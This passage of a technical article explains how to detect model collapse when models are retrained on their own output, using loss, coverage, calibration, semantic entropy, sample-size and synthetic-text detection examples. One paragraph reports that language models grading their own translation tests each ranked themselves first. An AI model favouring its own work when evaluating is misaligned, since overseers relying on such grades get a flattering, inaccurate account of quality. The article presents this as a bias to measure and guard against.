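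Reichert and colleagues argue that hallucinations occur in so many different conditions because they reflect something basic about perception. The brain may always generate part of what a person perceives, so many kinds of fault could let this activity run unchecked. A comparison between people and AI can likewise be about information rather than causes. For example, the same formula describes a drifting body clock and a model that overestimates heights, although the clock depends on brain cells and the model on arithmetic.

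This defence supports only the expectations that a system without outside correction will rely on what it has already learned or assumed, and that any correction has to be ongoing. It gives no reason to expect that every collapsed model will produce vivid inventions, or that the vocabulary of a student who spends three days in goggles will shrink. The chains of students and finches are a better guide to the effects of retraining, because their learners also had only their predecessors' output to learn from.

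## How to detect the degradation

A model that trains on its own output gets better at predicting that output, so it will look healthy on any test made from similar text. Suppose retraining has changed the clinic model's shares from 90% colds, 9% influenza and 1% tuberculosis to 95%, 4.99% and 0.01%. If the test records have shares $p_i$ and the model gives the diseases probabilities $q_i$, its average loss is

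$$-\sum_i p_i\ln q_i.$$

When each version of the model is tested on its own records, the loss falls from 0.36 to 0.20, which looks like an improvement, but on real patients' records it rises from 0.36 to 0.41.

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal et al., 2025) reports a similar bias when language models wrote and graded their own tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which models have little training data. All three then translated every text into English, and the model that wrote each text graded all three translations. Averaged over four languages, every model ranked itself first. The bias shrank when an independent program did the grading, but part of it came from the texts themselves. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and models translated their own broken texts better than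 their competitors did. So a model whose writing has degenerated can produce a test that hides the problem.

### Reference data and how it goes bad

To detect degradation, a developer needs reference data that the model did not produce. People wrote nearly all the text that predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it is one source. However, it contains nothing about later events, and because language changes, a new model that has not degraded may still predict it slightly worse than an older model did. Some organisations also lack enough of it. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) points out that clinical records and internal company documents from before the release may be scarce.

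Old public text also leaks into training data. Suppose a model answers 70% of 1,000 reference questions correctly. Its successor has seen 300 of them in training and gets 95% of those right, but only 60% of the others. Its total score is 70.5%, so the leak hides a drop of ten percentage points on the questions it hasn't seen. Keeping some questions private helps, but they gradually become less useful if developers keep using them to choose between models.

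Test questions about events after the training cutoff can't have leaked into the training data, at least until the next model trains on reports of those events. But they can't measure what a model has lost, because the events weren't in its training data. Another model may also have written the reports, so official records are a safer source for the answers than a web search.

Direct measurements, such as laboratory results or sensor readings, don't depend on what anyone has written, but they cost more and cover only what somebody can measure. They also go out of date. If an outbreak doubles the share of patients with tuberculosis, last year's figure of 1% is the wrong one to compare with the model's output. And a diagnosis is no longer independent of the model if the doctor entered it after reading the model's suggestion.

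### Loss, coverage and variety

Average loss hides damage to rare cases even on good reference data. In the clinic example, reducing the model's probability for tuberculosis by a factor of 100 added only $0.01\times\ln 100\approx0.046$ to the loss. The higher probability for colds subtracted slightly more than that, so the average loss fell slightly.

Researchers who study image generators often use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which combines image quality and variety in one number. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, pointed out that such a number can't show whether a generator makes poor images or fails to make some kinds of images at all. They proposed two scores instead. Precision is roughly the share of generated examples that resemble real data, and recall is the share of real data that the generator could have produced.

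*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) gives a simpler way to estimate precision and recall. A neural network turns each image into a list of features, and each real image gets a neighbourhood that extends to one of its nearest real neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these neighbourhoods. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one neighbourhood built the same way around the generated images.

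Precision and recall can differ widely. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) lists published results for generators trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. BigGAN-deep has a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.28, while DiT-XL/2 has 0.83 and 0.57. Someone judging only individual images would probably prefer BigGAN-deep, although it covers about half as much of the real variety.

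Recall can be too high, because a generated image far from the others gets a very large neighbourhood, which may include real images that the generator can't make. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) replaces recall with a score called coverage, which counts the real images that have a generated image in their own neighbourhood.

Recall also depends on whether a kind of example is present, not on how common it is. The clinic model would have perfect recall as long as it sometimes produced tuberculosis, and if tuberculosis vanished, recall would fall only to 99%. The method in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) shows where the loss has occurred. If $p$ is the real density of some kind of example and $q$ the model's, a suitable ratio is

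$$r=\frac{2p}{p+q}.$$

Dividing a case's share of the real data by the average of its shares in the real data and the model's output gives 1 where the two shares match, close to 2 where the model has lost real cases, and close to 0 where the model produces things that don't occur. For tuberculosis, the result would be 1.33 once the model's share had halved, and 1.98 once it had fallen to 0.01%.

Diversity scores are easier to compute because they need only the model's output and an earlier value for comparison. Xie and Hu recommend watching for a fall in entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability, and in the number of different word sequences. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, is also common. But random strings of words would score very well on all of these, and so would the clinic model if it sampled at a temperature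 of 2 and wrote far too many tuberculosis records. A developer should therefore investigate a large rise as well as a large fall.

None of these scores measures whether a model's statements are true. Checking that requires questions with known answers, including many about facts that appear only a few times in the training text. Xie and Hu report that performance on rare subjects falls early in a collapse, and Keisha and colleagues found that a model can lose facts while its text stays fluent. Such a test can't detect the loss of facts that its questions don't cover.

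### Confidence after retraining

A model's confidence can become less reliable even when its accuracy stays the same. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (*Temperature, Not Knowledge*, 2026) had a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 3,000 questions and then train on its own answers, for five rounds. They tested each version on 600 separate multiple-choice questions.

| | Before | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
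| Accuracy on all questions | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy on the fifth with the highest confidence | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Over the first four rounds of retraining, the entropy of the model's generated answers fell by 60%, but its expected calibration error changed by only 0.015. The original model already had an average confidence of 96%, so it had little room to become more overconfident. Sumit and colleagues revealed the change by correcting the original model's confidence and applying the same correction to the final model, which was then overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. Accuracy also fell among the fifth of questions answered most confidently, but that group contains only 120 questions, so the drop amounts to about eight answers. However, a related measure that gives more weight to confident answers fell clearly in all three runs.

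Falling entropy is a useful warning sign because it can be measured without labeled answers, but it doesn't replace a calibration test. In one run, the researchers trained on each answer once instead of twice and sampled without cutting off unlikely tokens. Entropy stayed flat, but the model ended up underconfident by 7.3 points.

### Disagreement among repeated answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when someone asks the same question again. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a test. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the semantic entropy is

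$$-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k.$$

If a model is asked for someone's birthday ten times, the entropy of its answers is zero if all ten agree, 1.03 nats if they split five, three and two, and 2.30 nats if all ten differ.

Researchers often score such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignores meaning. Farquhar and colleagues say semantic entropy detects arbitrary errors but does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

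Semantic entropy can miss errors that a model repeats, which is a serious limit for monitoring a retrained model, because narrower output means more repetition. If a model gives a wrong answer with 94% probability, ten samples will all agree on it about half the time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) separated errors that a model repeated every time from those that varied. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 for repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many repeated ones.

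Later mistakes in a long answer are also harder to detect. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in a run with the false claims that came straight after it. The later ones were nearly four times as common, but their semantic entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, was about 30% lower. A model can continue confidently once it has committed to a false premise.

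Several newer methods are meant to fill this gap. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, compared 13 of them on up to four models. For 39% to 99% of the questions that produced hallucinations, depending on the dataset, the answers all had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. On GPT-5.4, semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.62. A score based on the probabilities of individual tokens reached 0.56 to 0.81 but still missed many confident errors. No method was best in every test, and with 200 questions or fewer per dataset, many of the differences could be due to chance.

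A second model can check the first model's answers. Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time on some questions, and Llama 3.1 70B did the same on only 9.6% of them. Tan and colleagues improved detection by adding signals from inside a second model. A second model would help less if the two models had become similar by training on each other's output.

### A category that survives in name only

A count can stay normal while the items counted change. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) showed this in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, using small pictures of clothing, 20% of them bags and the rest T-shirts and tops. In each round, they trained a new generator on 72 new real pictures and 56 made by the previous generator. They added random noise to the codes from which the previous generator made its pictures.

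After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, so a developer who only counted bags would have seen nothing wrong. But the most typical bags, those that the classifier scored above the median for real bags, had fallen to 57% of their reference share, compared with 82% without the noise. The noise had turned some shirts into shapes that the classifier called bags and had made many of the typical bags less typical.

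Zhang and colleagues also forecast such losses without running all six rounds. They call a run a failure if typical bags end below half their reference share. The forecast starts with the number of bags in the training set. For a given generator, probability theory gives the exact distribution of the next count, because each training set is a random draw from real, unaltered synthetic and noisy synthetic pictures. To learn how generators respond, the researchers trained many of them for a single round on sets with different numbers of bags. The chance of failure is then

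$$R=\mu\,P_0P_1\cdots P_5\,h,$$

where $\mu$ lists the probabilities of the starting counts, each $P_t$ gives the chance of moving from one count to another, and $h$ gives the chance of failure for each final count.

In the noisy setting with 72 real pictures, the forecast failure rate was 34.6% and the observed rate was 35.4%. The average error across four image settings was 3.14 percentage points. On simple two-dimensional data, the average error was between 2.60 and 5.69 points for nine types of generator, but 16.38 for the tenth, a standard version of the DDIM diffusion sampler. That generator produced more and more outliers from round to round, so its behaviour in single rounds did not represent its behaviour in later rounds.

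These experiments are small, with 128 examples per round and one pair of image categories. The calibration also has to match the conditions. When the researchers used responses measured without noise, they predicted 8.8% failures instead of 35.4%. The forecasts are promising for planning how much real data to add, but nobody has tried them on a large language model.

### How many samples to check

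Counting rare cases takes more samples than it might seem. Suppose the clinic wants a 90% chance of detecting a drop in tuberculosis from 1% to 0.5% of the model's records, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm.

In $n$ records, the observed share varies around the true share $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The clinic raises an alarm if the observed share is below some threshold $c$. For 5% false alarms, $c$ must be 1.645 standard deviations below the healthy share $p_0=0.01$. For 90% detection, it must be 1.282 standard deviations above the damaged share $p_1=0.005$:

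$$p_0-1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}=c=p_1+1.282\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.282\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{0.1637+0.0904}{0.005}\right)^2\approx2{,}600.$$

A healthy model would produce about 26 tuberculosis records out of 2,600, and a damaged one about 13. The clinic should raise the alarm if it counts 17 or fewer. The formula uses a bell-curve approximation, but an exact calculation gives nearly the same result, with a 4% chance of a false alarm if the model is healthy and an 89% chance of detecting the damage if it isn't.

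| What the clinic wants to notice | Records needed |
|---|---|
| A fall from 1% to 0.5% | 2,600 |
| A fall from 1% to 0.8% | 19,300 |
| A fall from 0.1% to 0.05% | 26,000 |
| A fall from 1% to 0.5%, if a classifier also labels 1% of other records as tuberculosis | 6,100 |
| A fall from 1% to 0.5% in any of 100 categories, with a 5% chance of any false alarm | 7,000 |

These figures assume that the clinic knows the real share. If it has to estimate that share from a sample of real patients, it needs about 5,100 real records and 5,100 generated ones. Generating records costs little, so real data and reliable labels are likely to be the main expense.

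### Finding synthetic text before training

It's better to find problems in the data before a model trains on it. Many detectors of machine-written text use a language model to measure how predictable a passage is, since machine-written text tends to be unusually predictable. SynthSentry, a tool by Myakala and colleagues, applies a related idea to whole collections of text. It measures the variety of words, how quickly frequency drops from common word sequences to rare ones, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. It then calculates how far these features are from their usual values in older human text.

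SynthSentry distinguished synthetic from human documents with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.96 when its panel excluded the generator's model family, but each comparison used only 12 documents of each kind and two repetitions. In another test, word variety alone tracked the synthetic share better than the tool's combined score did. Calibration mattered a great deal. A simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean text flagged 21% of encyclopaedic, legal and clinical samples, while one set on separate clean text flagged 4% to 7% in every field. Most of these samples came from templates, so real documents could give different results.

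Myakala and colleagues also did not test SynthSentry on text from repeated rounds of retraining. It may detect machine writing, but nobody has shown that it measures how much damage that writing would do to a model trained on it. When the researchers removed more text than was synthetic, they began to delete the facts they wanted a model to learn.

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the pages it flags if AI-written pages are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, about the false-positive rate Bestvater and colleagues found for their detector. The table compares 10,000 recent web pages, of which 35% are AI-written, with 10,000 pages from an archive where only 0.5% are.

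| | Recent pages | Archive |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written pages | 3,500 | 50 |
| AI-written pages flagged | 3,150 | 45 |
| Human pages flagged | 65 | about 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 98% | 31% |

In the archive, more than two thirds of the flagged pages were written by humans. Deleting those pages would remove only 1% of the collection, but the loss could be serious if they were mostly one kind of text, such as legal forms or writing by non-native speakers. On the recent web, nearly every flag is correct, but 350 AI-written pages go unflagged and make up about 5% of the text left after filtering. Filtered new text is therefore usable as reference data for some purposes, though it is less clean than text from before 2022.

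A watermark can make false positives much rarer. In one common design, the generator uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves at each step and slightly raises the probability of one half. A reader won't notice, but anyone with the key can count the tokens that came from the favored halves. In 200 tokens of human text, the count would be about 100, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times0.5\times0.5}\approx7$. A count of 140 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such texts. But this works only if the generator's owner added a watermark and lets others check for it. Rewriting can also remove the watermark, so its absence doesn't show that a person wrote the text.

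### An order for the tests

A developer who retrains a model regularly could run the tests in this order, starting before training and ending with the model in use.

| Test | Failure it would catch first |
|---|---|
| Check where new data came from, then look for watermarks and run a calibrated detector | A sudden rise in synthetic text |
| Compare the entropy and word variety of the new model's output with earlier values | Narrowing caused by low temperatures or repeated training on the same answers |
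| Count known categories in several thousand outputs | Loss of rare cases |
| Within important categories, compare typical and unusual examples with real ones | A category that keeps its size but loses its usual content |
| Ask private questions about rare facts | False answers in fluent text |
| Check accuracy among the most confident answers, and confidence after a fixed correction | Growing overconfidence |
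| Measure loss on older human text and on new measurements | Broad damage, or a model that no longer fits a changed world |
| Sample repeated answers while the model is in use, and compare them with a second model's | Guesses on individual questions, and some repeated errors |

The developer should set a threshold for each warning sign before seeing the results, and run the same tests on the previous model so that a change in the tests isn't mistaken for a change in the model. Xie and Hu suggest returning to an earlier version when a warning sign crosses its threshold, so the developer must keep earlier versions.
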